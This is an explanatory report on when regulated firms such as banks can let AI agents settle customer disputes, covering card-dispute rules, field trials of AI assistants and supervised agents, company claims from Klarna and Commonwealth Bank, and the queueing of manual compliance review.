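# Delegating decisions to AI agents in regulated customer service

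## Customer decisions in regulated firms and who may make them

Regulated customer service means answering customers and settling their cases in industries where the law controls how firms treat them, such as banking, insurance and health care. Much of the work consists of small decisions, such as whether to refund a fee, pay a minor claim or renew a prescription. Software has long helped staff make these decisions. Some firms now let software built on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, settle certain cases with no person involved.

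An *AI assistant* drafts, summarises or suggests while a person decides. An *AI agent* chooses steps and carries out actions, such as issuing a refund. An agent may be able to issue a refund without having permission to do so, which is why *decision authority* matters more than either term. It is the right to settle a case in the firm's name without another person's approval. Firms already give employees this right within limits. The question is when a regulated firm can safely give some of it to an agent, and what it has to put in place first.

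### A disputed card charge

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman in Ohio reads her bank statement and finds that someone spent $140 on her debit card at a hardware shop two states away. She phones the bank and tells the adviser that she has never been there.

Her call starts a legal deadline for the bank. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, publishes the rule on electronic payment errors with an official commentary. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, a spoken notice is enough if it reaches the bank within 60 days after the bank sent the statement, identifies the account and explains why she thinks there is an error. The bank may ask her to confirm in writing, but it must start investigating without waiting for her letter. The adviser who takes the call can explain all this, cancel the card and log the dispute,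 but none of these steps decides whether she gets her money back.

Staff then gather facts. For a purchase in a shop, the bank has to verify the payment information, for instance by asking for a copy of the sales receipt. Investigators can also look at the customer's habits. The commentary to the parallel rule for credit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, lists steps that a card issuer may reasonably take: comparing the purchase with the customer's earlier ones, comparing its location with where she lives or normally shops, comparing signatures, and asking for a police report if she filed one. Suppose the investigator finds no similar earlier purchase and no sign that the customer was travelling. The investigator then writes a short note proposing a refund.

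Kenneth Benton, a regulations specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, explains in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (2025) that the bank bears the burden of proof when a customer says she did not authorise a payment. If the bank cannot establish that she authorised it, it must treat the payment as unauthorised and correct the error, subject to Regulation E's limits on her liability. The person deciding therefore has to ask whether the bank can prove her wrong, rather than whether her story sounds likely.

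A second person may check the decision. In *manual compliance review*, that person compares it with the rules before it takes effect. In *sampling review*, staff check a selection of decisions afterwards. In a sampling review that Benton describes, compliance staff take a sample of claims the bank has denied and confirm, for each one, that employees looked at all the relevant records and that the findings met the bank's burden of proof.

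Last, the bank must report the result to the customer within three business days of finishing its investigation. If it finds an error, it has one business day to correct it.

The case involves four jobs that people often group together as "handling" a dispute. Answering means giving the customer information without changing her balance or rights. Recommending means giving an opinion to someone inside the firm. Deciding means moving the money or refusing to move it. Reviewing means testing a decision that somebody else has made. In a small bank, one employee might do the first three in a single phone call.

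The line between an answer and a decision matters more once software does part of the work, because an answer can have the effect of a decision. Suppose a customer disputes a charge, a chatbot tells her it looks genuine, and she drops the claim. Under the US rules, a bank has no further duty to investigate once a customer voluntarily withdraws her claim. The outcome for her is the same as if the bank had refused the claim, but without the investigation that must come before a refusal.

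### What regulation adds

A bank handling a disputed charge has much less freedom to decide when to reply and what to say than an online shop handling a complaint about a late parcel, which mostly follows its own policy.

In the United States, the bank has ten business days to determine whether an error occurred. It may take up to 45 days from the customer's notice, but only if it provisionally credits the customer's account within the first ten business days and lets her use the money while it investigates. For debit-card purchases in shops, like the one in Ohio, the 45-day limit becomes 90 days. For credit cards, the issuer must acknowledge a written dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two complete billing cycles, and never later than 90 days. An issuer that fails to send its written explanation in time must generally credit the disputed amount, even if the charge was genuine.

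In Britain, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after the day it becomes aware of the payment, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds in writing to a person designated under the Proceeds of Crime Act. If the bank refuses and the customer complains, it has 15 business days to respond, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. Other complaints, such as one about how an insurer handled a claim, fall under the general limit in *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules*, set by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. Within eight weeks, the firm must either send a final response or explain the delay and tell the customer that she may already go to the ombudsman.

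Firms must also do more to refuse a claim than to grant it. Under either of the American schemes, a bank may refund the customer without investigating, but to refuse her it must first carry out a reasonable investigation and then explain its findings in writing. A credit-card issuer may not automatically deny a claim because the customer failed to file a police report. In Britain, a firm that rejects a complaint must give its reasons. A mistaken refund costs the bank $140, while a mistaken refusal costs the customer that amount and, if nobody investigated properly, also puts the bank in breach of the rule. Treating "decide the dispute" as a single task overlooks this difference, whether a person or an AI agent performs it.

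A bank needs good records to meet the same duties. If it refuses a customer's claim, she can ask for the documents behind the decision, and the bank must promptly supply copies in a form she can understand. A bank that cannot reconstruct why it refused will struggle to do that or to meet its burden of proof.

A British firm's final response must tell the customer that she may take her complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes between financial firms and consumers. The American error rule requires no such referral. It protects the customer through the investigation itself and her right to see the documents. A bank that has followed every step generally doesn't have to investigate again if she raises the same error, so the quality of the first decision matters more.

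### How firms delegate to people

Large banks set written limits on the refunds each level of staff can approve, so a $140 refund doesn't need a director's approval. Team leaders have higher limits than front-line advisers, and specialists have higher limits still. If advisers at the Ohio bank could settle disputes of up to $100, the $140 dispute would go to a team leader.

The FCA's *Complaint handling* (2014) gives an old but unusually detailed account of such limits. Between September 2013 and April 2014, the regulator studied 15 large British banks, building societies and insurers, and had them run fictitious complaints through their own procedures. All 15 capped the redress that staff could pay, both at first contact and in the dedicated complaints teams, and the cap was often lower for first-contact staff.

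Staff authority was limited by the type of complaint as well as the amount of money. Some first-contact staff had no authority to settle complaints, and those who did generally used it on simple ones, such as re-sending documents or refunding fees. The regulator did not object to lower limits for front-line staff, provided they left complex or sensitive complaints alone and knew when to pass a case on (*escalation*). Limits that are too low also cause problems, because customers generally fare better with a single point of contact and find repeated hand-offs frustrating.

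The exercise also showed that an approval limit caps the cost of any one bad decision, but the quality of decisions below the limit depends on training, guidance and checking. The firms almost always offered redress in the test cases, as the regulator thought they should, but the amounts varied between firms and within them. Front-line staff frequently offered less than specialists did. Staff did not always follow their own firm's policy, for example on which interest rate to add to a payment. Some of the front-line results were hypothetical, because those employees would not normally have settled such a complaint, and practice may well have changed since 2014, but the general point still holds.

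A firm that lets an AI agent refund customers up to a fixed amount is using this same arrangement. The cap is fairly easy to build into software. It is much harder to write system permissions that meet the regulator's other condition, that whoever holds the authority must recognise when a case is too complex or too sensitive for them.

### From assistant to agent

In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review its board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, an executive director. Mills (2026) argues that the important change comes when AI stops supporting action and starts taking it. An assistant summarises a file so that a person can decide what to do, whereas an agent with access to the firm's tools can update a customer's record or initiate a payment itself.

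Mills warns that vendors and firms use the word "agentic" loosely, sometimes for old workflows that follow fixed rules. A script that refunds every disputed charge under $10 makes no choices, even though no person is involved. Mills says a genuine agent decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person for input. For regulation, the important questions are narrower and easier to check: what the system is permitted to do, how much it decides alone, and where human approval is required.

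Mills describes the change using a scale of five roles drawn from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which Feng and colleagues published in July 2025. The role names describe the person, not the software, so the "consultant" is the human whom the AI consults.

| Human role | Division of work | In the disputed charge |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool, on demand | An investigator asks for a summary of six months of card payments and does everything else |
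| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | The software points out the distance from home, the investigator requests the shop's receipt, and together they revise the case file |
| Consultant | AI leads and recommends; the person guides and decides | The software proposes a $140 refund with reasons, and the investigator accepts or rejects the proposal |
| Approver | AI prepares the action; the person authorises it | The software has the credit and the letter ready, and neither leaves the bank until a team leader agrees |
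| Observer | AI acts within boundaries; the person monitors outcomes | The software refunds the $140 and tells the customer; staff later look at samples, totals and complaints |

In the first three roles, the software is roughly an assistant. With an approver, it is an agent because it chooses steps and carries them out, but the bank still reserves decision authority for people. The agent holds that authority itself only when the person's role is observer.

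Mills does not predict that every service will move through the whole scale, and few had gone far along it by mid-2026. In their early deployments, retail financial firms mostly kept people as operators or collaborators. More than half of the firms in one industry survey were piloting or using agentic AI, though usually in a limited way and under human oversight. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) is also advice, not law, and its seven recommendations are matters "for the FCA Board to consider".

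The step at issue here is the one from approver to observer. Before it, a person has agreed to each refund, however much of the work the software does, and the bank can ask that person why. After it, the $140 refund goes out without anyone having looked at it. People instead set the limits beforehand and study the results afterwards. Mills finds the regulatory framework sound overall, but links the observer role to deeper problems of consent, accountability, auditing and redress than any of the earlier roles.

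Disputed charges are hard to classify. Mills's examples of the observer role include AI that resolves customer servicing from end to end while people review quality and complaints. But the same review lists disputed transactions among the higher-risk work that is more likely to need human approval, review or escalation. The two positions are compatible because disputes vary widely, from a fee that the bank charged twice to a claim that a relative emptied the account.

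Mills expects firms to start by automating what is routine and easy to reverse. Whether a bank can reverse an agent's $140 refund depends on the card. With an American debit card, a bank that later finds no error can take back a provisional credit, provided it tells the customer the date and amount and, for five business days, keeps honouring cheques and standing payments that the credit would have covered. With a credit card, the issuer may not reverse the credit after the deadline for resolving the dispute, even if new evidence shows that the customer was mistaken.

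A bank can give an agent different roles in different disputes. Under *bounded delegation*, the agent decides cases within its *decision limits* and escalates the rest. The firm sets these limits in advance by amount, type of case or effect on the customer. The Ohio bank might let an agent refund $140 to a customer who has never disputed a charge before, but require a person to approve every refusal, whatever the amount.

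## What AI does to response times and the quality of service

When a customer disputes a charge, her bank can measure its speed in several ways. *Time to first reply* runs from her message to the first answer. *Handling time* is how long the conversation lasts, or how long staff work on the case. *Time to final resolution* runs until she has no further reason to contact the bank about the charge. AI can shorten one of these without changing the others.

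A chatbot could answer the woman in Ohio within two seconds, at any hour, without bringing her any closer to getting her $140 back. Suppose the hardware shop takes six days to send the bank a copy of the receipt, and an investigator then needs 45 minutes to write up the case. Software that cuts the writing to 12 minutes saves the bank 33 minutes of labour but barely shortens the customer's six-day wait.

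Firms and their suppliers often fail to distinguish the time it takes to write a reply from the time a customer waits for it. Nationwide, a British building society, used the language model GPT-4 to help write letters to customers. City AM's *Nationwide warns returns from corporate AI are still hard to measure* reports that this cut the average time taken from around 45 minutes to between 10 and 15. Microsoft, which supplies the software, presents the same figures on its web page *Nationwide* as a fall in "average response times". Staff review each letter before it goes out, and the figures don't show how long customers waited for one, although a customer might take "response times" to mean an answer within 15 minutes.

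Handling time can also fall because a conversation ends too soon. If the problem persists, the customer comes back, and the firm records two short chats instead of one long one. The better studies therefore count *repeat contacts*, in which a customer returns with the same problem within a set number of days. These are common even when human agents handle every conversation. Many studies also use customer ratings, which measure how customers felt about the service, but usually only a minority of customers leave a rating.

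### Staff with an AI assistant

The best-known early study is *Generative AI at Work*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published in 2025 after circulating drafts from 2023. They followed 5,172 support workers as a business-software company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced workers gained the most. The data come from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the company did not assign access at random. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as the source of the idea that an assistant passes on good workers' habits to newer ones.

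Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a much larger randomised trial on Taobao, its main online marketplace, from 23 January to 19 February 2024. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed 5,940 workers in their first year, of whom 2,895 received an AI assistant. The workers handled after-sales problems such as returns, refunds and delivery charges. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. A worker could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it, and customers saw only what the worker sent.

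The researchers compared the two groups' results before and during the trial, using about 2.56 million chats. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1%. Average ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, from 3.46, and the share of rated chats scoring one or two fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. Customers got in touch again within three days after 38% of chats, and the assistant made no measurable difference to that rate.

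One reason for such small effects is that workers used a suggestion in only about 22% of chats, and 18% of those with access never used one. Ni and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of use itself by taking the effect of randomly assigned access and scaling it up by the amount of use it caused. Comparing users with non-users directly would have been misleading because weaker and newer workers used the assistant more. For a worker who moved from never using the suggestions to always using them, they estimate a 27.6% fall in the time to identify the problem, a 4.1% fall in chat length and a rise of 0.18 points in ratings. Repeat contacts still did not change.

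Ni and colleagues attribute this last result to limits on what workers were permitted to do. Alibaba's operating procedures fixed which solutions staff could offer and did not change during the trial. The assistant helped workers reach and explain a solution sooner, but it could not add new solutions or give workers more authority to use existing ones. Better drafting won't help customers who return because the worker lacked the authority to fix their problem. Changing decision authority might help them, but this trial did not test that.

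The average also does not show that the best workers did worse with AI. Ni and colleagues divided staff into fifths by their ratings before the trial. Access to AI raised the bottom fifth's ratings by 0.81 points, a very large effect on this scale, and lowered the top fifth's by 0.28 points. In the top fifth, the share of dissatisfied customers rose by 7 points and repeat contacts by 0.9 points. These workers still had higher ratings than the bottom fifth, but the gap was smaller than before.

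The likely cause is that Taobao staff handle nearly three chats at a time. When top workers used the assistant, they spent an estimated 27% more time away from each customer while writing to others, and took 9% longer to reply overall. More of their customers came back within ten minutes, which suggests that the chat had closed with something unanswered. The evidence for the extra time away is statistically weak, though the slower replies and quick returns fit the same explanation. These workers were also "top" only relative to others in the trial, where the average worker had been in the job for about four months. The result may not apply to a complaints specialist with ten years' experience who takes one case at a time.

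A third study, by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, had similar results for repeat problems. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises their year-long experiment with 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations. Staff with AI suggestions replied 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy and information. But when customers complained repeatedly about the same problem, such as faulty delivery, their mood barely improved because messages could not fix the underlying fault.

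Zhang and Narayandas also found a case in which a faster reply did harm. When customers reached a person only after a chatbot had failed to help them, a very quick answer made them suspect that they were still talking to the bot, and a slower reply improved their mood. A firm that judges its staff by their time to first reply would miss this effect.

### An agent that answers customers under supervision

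In August 2024 Alibaba tested a different arrangement, in which an AI agent handled chats under a worker's supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of the workers supervised the agent while still handling other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent.

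Alibaba let the agent handle only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study. Each of these chats had a named worker who could watch it and take over. A separate program also monitored the chat and escalated it when it detected a problem the agent couldn't handle, or signs that the customer was frustrated or doubtful.

Across all chats, handling time fell by about 3%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts. In eligible chats, it fell by about 15%. (The published figure of 16.8% is a difference in logarithms, which is close to the percentage change when changes are small but not for some of the figures below.) Ratings of eligible chats fell by 0.41 points, ten times the average gain from access to the assistant in the first trial.

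The effect on repeat contacts is less certain. Customers with eligible chats returned within seven days 2.3 percentage points more often when their worker had the agent. That estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with either no change or a rise of about five points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the increase became statistically significant. The trial therefore doesn't show that workers with the agent resolved eligible cases as lastingly as workers alone did.

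Wang and colleagues then took the 11,069 chats that the agent had started and matched each with a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish.

| What happened in the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Duration, as published | Duration, converted from logarithms | Repeat contacts within seven days | Rating, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
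| The monitor flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| The monitor flagged an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

A person had to take over in 65% of the chats, and on average those chats took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. All the time saved came from the 35% that the AI agent finished alone. Customers in those chats came back about as often as customers who chatted with a person, but gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated, since its solutions seem to have worked. Weighted by their share of chats, the ones the agent finished alone account for well over half of the overall fall in ratings. Chats with angry customers account for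 much less of it, because there were few of them.

Technical escalations worked well apart from the delay. When the agent reached a request it could not handle, the monitor called a worker, and the customer ended up about as satisfied as if a person had handled the conversation from the start. These handovers usually came early, before the customer had much reason to be annoyed.

The monitor tended to flag upset customers late in the chat, after several fruitless exchanges. Workers who took over at that point made less effort than those who took over after a technical escalation. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10, and replied slightly more slowly. They also asked fewer questions, offered fewer solutions and showed less initiative, although their messages were just as empathetic. Wang and colleagues compare this with learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying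 when effort seems pointless. A worker who takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong may see little chance of saving it, and so apologise without doing much to solve the problem.

Workers who stepped in without waiting for the monitor did better. They took over earlier and put in about as much effort as workers did after technical escalations. Their customers still gave lower ratings than customers who had spoken only to a person, but may have returned less often. Wang and colleagues conclude that the timing of a takeover matters more than whether a person or a program triggers it.

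These comparisons probably overstate the harm that late takeovers do. Alibaba assigned workers to the two groups at random, but which customers became angry was not random. The upset group consists of conversations that had already gone badly, while the matched chats with human workers include both good and bad ones. Matching on the type of problem, the customer's history and similar facts cannot remove that difference. Some of these customers might have been just as dissatisfied if a person had handled the whole chat. The drop in workers' effort is better evidence for the researchers' explanation, because it compares one kind of takeover with another. However, workers may also do less because angry customers give them less information to work with.

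The agent also affected chats it did not handle. Workers who supervised it gave more attention to their other customers, switching away from them less often. Those chats became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. The gain was small, but it applied to 94% of all chats and helps explain why overall ratings did not fall.

Managers have to decide whether workers should supervise the software full time or also serve their own customers. Full-time supervisors might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the software had already frustrated, and could gradually forget how to handle ordinary cases. Workers who do both jobs keep their skills and give their own customers more attention, but may notice trouble too late. Wang and colleagues do not recommend one arrangement over the other.

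### Complaints, patients' messages and overdue debts

Regulated firms have published less rigorous evidence, most of it about AI assistants. Yorkshire Building Society, a British mutual with more than three million customers, uses three AI tools in its complaints work. It calls them agents, but they are assistants, because staff still make the decisions. Microsoft's *How Yorkshire Building Society is using AI to give colleagues more time* reports the firm's own estimates that the tool for summarising long complaints saves seven minutes per use and the tool for drafting final responses saves up to 26 minutes. ITPro's *Yorkshire Building Society touts customer service gains with AI agents* repeats these figures, so it adds no independent evidence.

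The savings are plausible, because complaint files are long and final responses must be written carefully. But 26 minutes is the maximum saving in staff time. A British firm has up to eight weeks to send a final response, so a customer may not notice the difference unless the firm uses the time saved to reach her case sooner. The society's estimates do not include how often customers reject the response and take the complaint further, which would be a better measure of its quality.

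Total savings also depend on whether staff use the tool. Lauren Littlefield, a managing director at Deloitte Consulting, told Banking Dive in 2026 that uptake among bank contact-centre staff "is not what banks would have hoped". Workers used to eight screens do not readily switch to one that prompts them in real time. One of her clients had more success by introducing summaries first and adding other functions gradually. Littlefield is not a neutral observer, because she advises banks on these projects, but Alibaba's workers were also slow to start using their assistant.

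Health services have tried similar drafting tools for patients' messages. In 2024, Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues at the University of California San Diego reported in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* that doctors who received AI drafts spent about 22% longer reading, wrote replies that were about 18% longer, and replied no faster. The same year, Patricia Garcia and colleagues at Stanford described a five-week pilot in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*. Clinicians used about a fifth of the drafts and also saved no measurable time, but they reported less strain and exhaustion from their work.

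Neither study randomised its clinicians, and both tested models from 2023. Today's models would easily write better drafts, which should need less editing. But a doctor who is responsible for the reply still has to read the patient's message and check the draft against it, and the time this takes falls more slowly than the time spent typing.

The best experiment from a financial firm is in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied debt collection at a large Chinese online lender using data from April 2021 to December 2023. Each month the company set aside a random tenth of its larger newly overdue debts and split them in half. Human callers handled one half from the second day after the missed payment. AI callers handled the other half from the second day to the fifth, with no employee on the line, and human callers took over on the sixth.

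By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers. The gap shrank to 2 points by the tenth day and 0.8 points by the thirtieth, then hardly changed for the rest of the year. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to pay late in each of the next 12 months.

A second comparison covers borrowers who rarely or never reached a person. The lender left nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to the AI callers and passed larger ones to people within six days. Debts just below the limit should otherwise be similar to those just above it. Near the limit, the AI callers were about 9 points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year.

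On the first call a borrower answered, conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter on average than those with human callers. The share of borrowers who promised to pay was also 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. A lender that looked only at handling time would have seen an improvement and missed these results. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

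The AI callers, which the company introduced in 2018, were primitive by current standards. They sorted the borrower's replies into seven categories, answered from a script, and spoke in an obviously artificial voice. We can therefore infer little about a voice agent in late 2026 from the size of the gap. The lasting effect of a bad first contact is more interesting, because Alibaba's workers also struggled to recover conversations that software had begun. The causes seem to differ, though, since Taobao's customers were frustrated, while the borrowers may simply not have taken the caller seriously.

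Money collected is also the lender's measure of success, and the borrower may judge a call differently. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* reports that people in a study across 11 European countries felt less judged in scripted calls from an AI voice assistant than in scripted calls from a person. Someone who cannot afford a payment may be better off if nobody talks her into promising it. A regulator would want to know whether borrowers could afford the payments they promised, which neither the amount collected nor the borrowers' feelings can show.

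### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two financial firms made strong public claims about AI in customer service and later had to qualify them. Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting online shoppers pay later, announced in February 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. According to other company figures reported by Fortune (2024), the chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats, conversations lasted two minutes on average compared with 11 before, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year.

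All of these are Klarna's own figures, and the comparison of two minutes with 11 was not controlled. A chatbot that takes most of the simple questions will have short conversations whatever its quality. In the second Alibaba trial, researchers matched similar chats and found that those the agent finished alone were about half as long as those handled by a person. Klarna's figures imply a fall of more than 80%. Neither Alibaba trial found a general fall in repeat contacts. Klarna may have had a better system or a more suitable mix of questions, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

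In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He said the company would invest in human support. Fortune (2025) reported a more limited change than the retreat from AI described in much of the coverage. Klarna was hiring freelance customer service workers for its outsourcing division but kept its policy of not replacing other employees who left. A spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first".

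Klarna brought some people back but kept to its original plan, and the AI's share of the work continued to grow. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the system was doing the work of more than 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). These figures measure volume and cost, so they do not show whether Klarna had fixed the quality problem he admitted six months earlier. By November 2026 Klarna was extending AI well beyond support. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds products and buys them for the customer, and opened a waiting list for it.

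In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. It admitted that it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors when it judged the jobs unnecessary.

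Even if the bot did deflect 2,000 calls a week, the number of staff a bank needs would still depend on how many calls remain and how long they take. When software answers the easy questions, the remaining calls are likely to be harder and longer on average. If they are, a bank that cuts jobs in proportion to the calls avoided will have too few staff.

Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, describes a CommBank platform that handles more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month. A central agent works out what each customer wants and routes the conversation. Simple questions go to a conversational bot, and questions about public information go to a system that looks up current material before answering. Regulated matters, such as fraud disputes, follow a fixed path. If a customer's words suggest that she is vulnerable, a specialist takes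 over and receives a summary of the conversation. The bank is now extending the routing agent beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

Commonwealth Bank says that about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. This figure is hard to interpret without a count of repeat contacts. On Taobao, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days, even though people handled almost all of those chats. The bank could be counting a customer who gives up on the chat and phones the next morning as resolved. The figure also covers only self-service messaging, while the contact centre was still taking about 50,000 phone calls a day.

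### How far the retail results carry over

The randomised trials of modern AI in customer service come from online shops, so applying their results to a bank or an insurer requires some judgement. The finding that a faster chat need not mean a faster resolution probably applies even more strongly to regulated work. A Taobao chat lasts less than eight minutes, and the worker can often settle the matter during it. A disputed card charge may take days, most of which the bank spends waiting for documents, an investigator or manual compliance review. Shortening the conversation by 3%, or even by half, barely affects that total. Large reductions would have to come from cutting the waiting, for instance by giving an AI agent authority to refund a clear case at once.

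The retail measures of quality work less well in regulated services. Alibaba's researchers counted ratings and repeat contacts, and neither shows whether the decision was right. In a shop this may not matter much, because a customer who doesn't get her refund usually knows it and complains. But a bank's customer may believe a confident but wrong explanation of her rights, give the chat five stars and not contact the bank again. That would look like good service on both measures. A regulated firm therefore also needs to review a sample of the AI agent's answers, including some where the customer seemed satisfied.

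The staff also differ. Alibaba's workers were remote, mostly new, and often busy with several customers at once. In the second trial, Alibaba paid them per chat and excluded chats eligible for the agent from their quality bonus. That exclusion may have given them little reason to win over an angry customer. A complaints handler at a building society works under different incentives and may spend hours on a single case. The losses among Alibaba's best workers, which seem to have come from handling several chats at once, might not occur there. But senior staff in regulated firms may have more to lose from a tool that interrupts an established way of working.

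The agent in the second trial dates from mid-2024, and models have improved a lot since then. A current agent would probably finish far more than 35% of its chats alone, and might also sound less irritating. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much work an agent can do in late 2026. Its findings about takeovers depend less on the quality of the model, because some customers will need a person however good the agent is, and a worker who takes over late will find them angrier and can do less for them.

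In the cases that matter most, regulated firms have more customers who are distressed without sounding angry. A shopper whose parcel is late may be annoyed, but someone whose relative has emptied their account may be frightened or ashamed, and a program that monitors for anger may miss this. Commonwealth Bank passes vulnerable customers to a specialist whether or not they are angry, which avoids the weakness in Alibaba's monitor. But the software still has to detect the vulnerability from what the customer types or says. For some types of case, such as a bereavement or suspected abuse by a relative, a firm could instead send the customer to a person from the start, though the agent would then save less time.

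## Manual compliance review: how queues form and what reviewers catch

A letter that took 12 minutes to draft may wait days for a reviewer to approve it. Firms accept this delay because they expect the reviewer to catch mistakes before the letter reaches a customer. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long cases wait and how many mistakes reviewers find.

### What the reviewer does

Suppose the investigator at the Ohio bank wants to refuse the $140 refund because the customer has shopped at the same hardware chain before. The reviewer opens a file with the customer's account of events, the customer's recent payments, the shop's receipt and a draft refusal letter. She checks that the bank is within its deadline, that the investigator looked at the relevant records and that the evidence meets the bank's burden of proof. One earlier purchase from the same chain probably isn't enough.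 She can then approve the refusal, correct the letter, ask for more evidence or grant the refund, and she records what she did and why.

Firms differ in how much they let a reviewer change. If she can only approve a file or send it back, every objection makes work for a colleague and puts the case through the queue twice, so a busy reviewer has a reason to let doubtful files through. The information she is given matters just as much. If she sees only an AI assistant's summary of the evidence, she can check whether a refusal follows from the summary, but she can't discover that the summary left out a police report.

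Mills warns that saying a person remains "in the loop" will not be enough. Firms will need to specify what they expect that person to do, what information the person gets, when the person can intervene, how the firm records a challenge and how escalation works. Few of these points concern the software itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats oversight as primarily a problem of organisational design, with screen design secondary.

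The same work distinguishes three roles: a person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors and steps in when something goes wrong, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Manual compliance review puts a person in the loop, while sampling review puts a person over the loop because the decisions have already taken effect.

Suppose a firm makes 800 decisions a day, 2% of them are wrong, and a careful reviewer notices three wrong decisions out of four. If reviewers check every decision before release, they stop 12 of the 16 daily errors. If they check a random 5% after release with the same care, they find about three errors a week, and the affected customers have already received the wrong answer. But sampling doesn't delay any customer, and after a few months it gives the firm a fair estimate of its error rate. Reviewers could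 also spend far more time on each sampled file. The right sample size depends on how rare and how serious the errors are.

Software can also check every decision as it happens. Mills expects some firms to rely less on periodic review and manual sampling and more on continuous monitoring. This should work well for anything a rule can express, such as a missed deadline or a refund above the limit. It is harder to monitor whether the investigator misunderstood the customer's story, and if a firm uses one language model to check another, both may misread it in the same way.

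### Why the queue grows

Three numbers describe a review queue: how many cases are waiting, how many the reviewers complete each day, and how long a case waits. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects them:

cases waiting = completion rate × average wait

If 2,000 cases are waiting and reviewers complete 800 a day, the average wait is 2.5 days. This calculation follows from Little's law, which holds for long-run averages in a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking, whatever order the reviewers work in. If the queue is growing, dividing the number of waiting cases by the daily completion rate still gives a good estimate of the wait for a case that joins at the back.

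The length of the queue depends heavily on how busy the reviewers are. *Utilisation*, written u, is the number of cases arriving divided by the number reviewers could handle. In the simplest model, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random, and some cases take much longer than others. The average wait before a review starts is u/(1−u) times the average length of a review.

| Cases arriving per day, if reviewers can handle 800 | Utilisation | u/(1−u) |
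|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 1 |
| 630 | 79% | 3.7 |
| 760 | 95% | 19 |
| 784 | 98% | 49 |
| 800 or more | 100% or more | The queue has no stable length |

When a single reviewer spends 24 minutes on each case, cases wait an average of about an hour and a half at 79% utilisation and more than seven and a half hours at 95%. Waits grow because the reviewer can't save idle time on Tuesday for a rush on Wednesday, and at 95% she has very little slack for catching up afterwards.

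A large team with a shared queue has much shorter waits than the formula suggests, because each case goes to whoever is free first. With 40 reviewers who can handle 800 cases a day in total, the average wait at 95% of capacity, or 760 cases a day, would be under ten minutes. Even with waits this short, the team has room for only 40 more cases a day. If one reviewer in ten is off sick, capacity falls to 720 and the backlog grows by 40 cases a day until they return.

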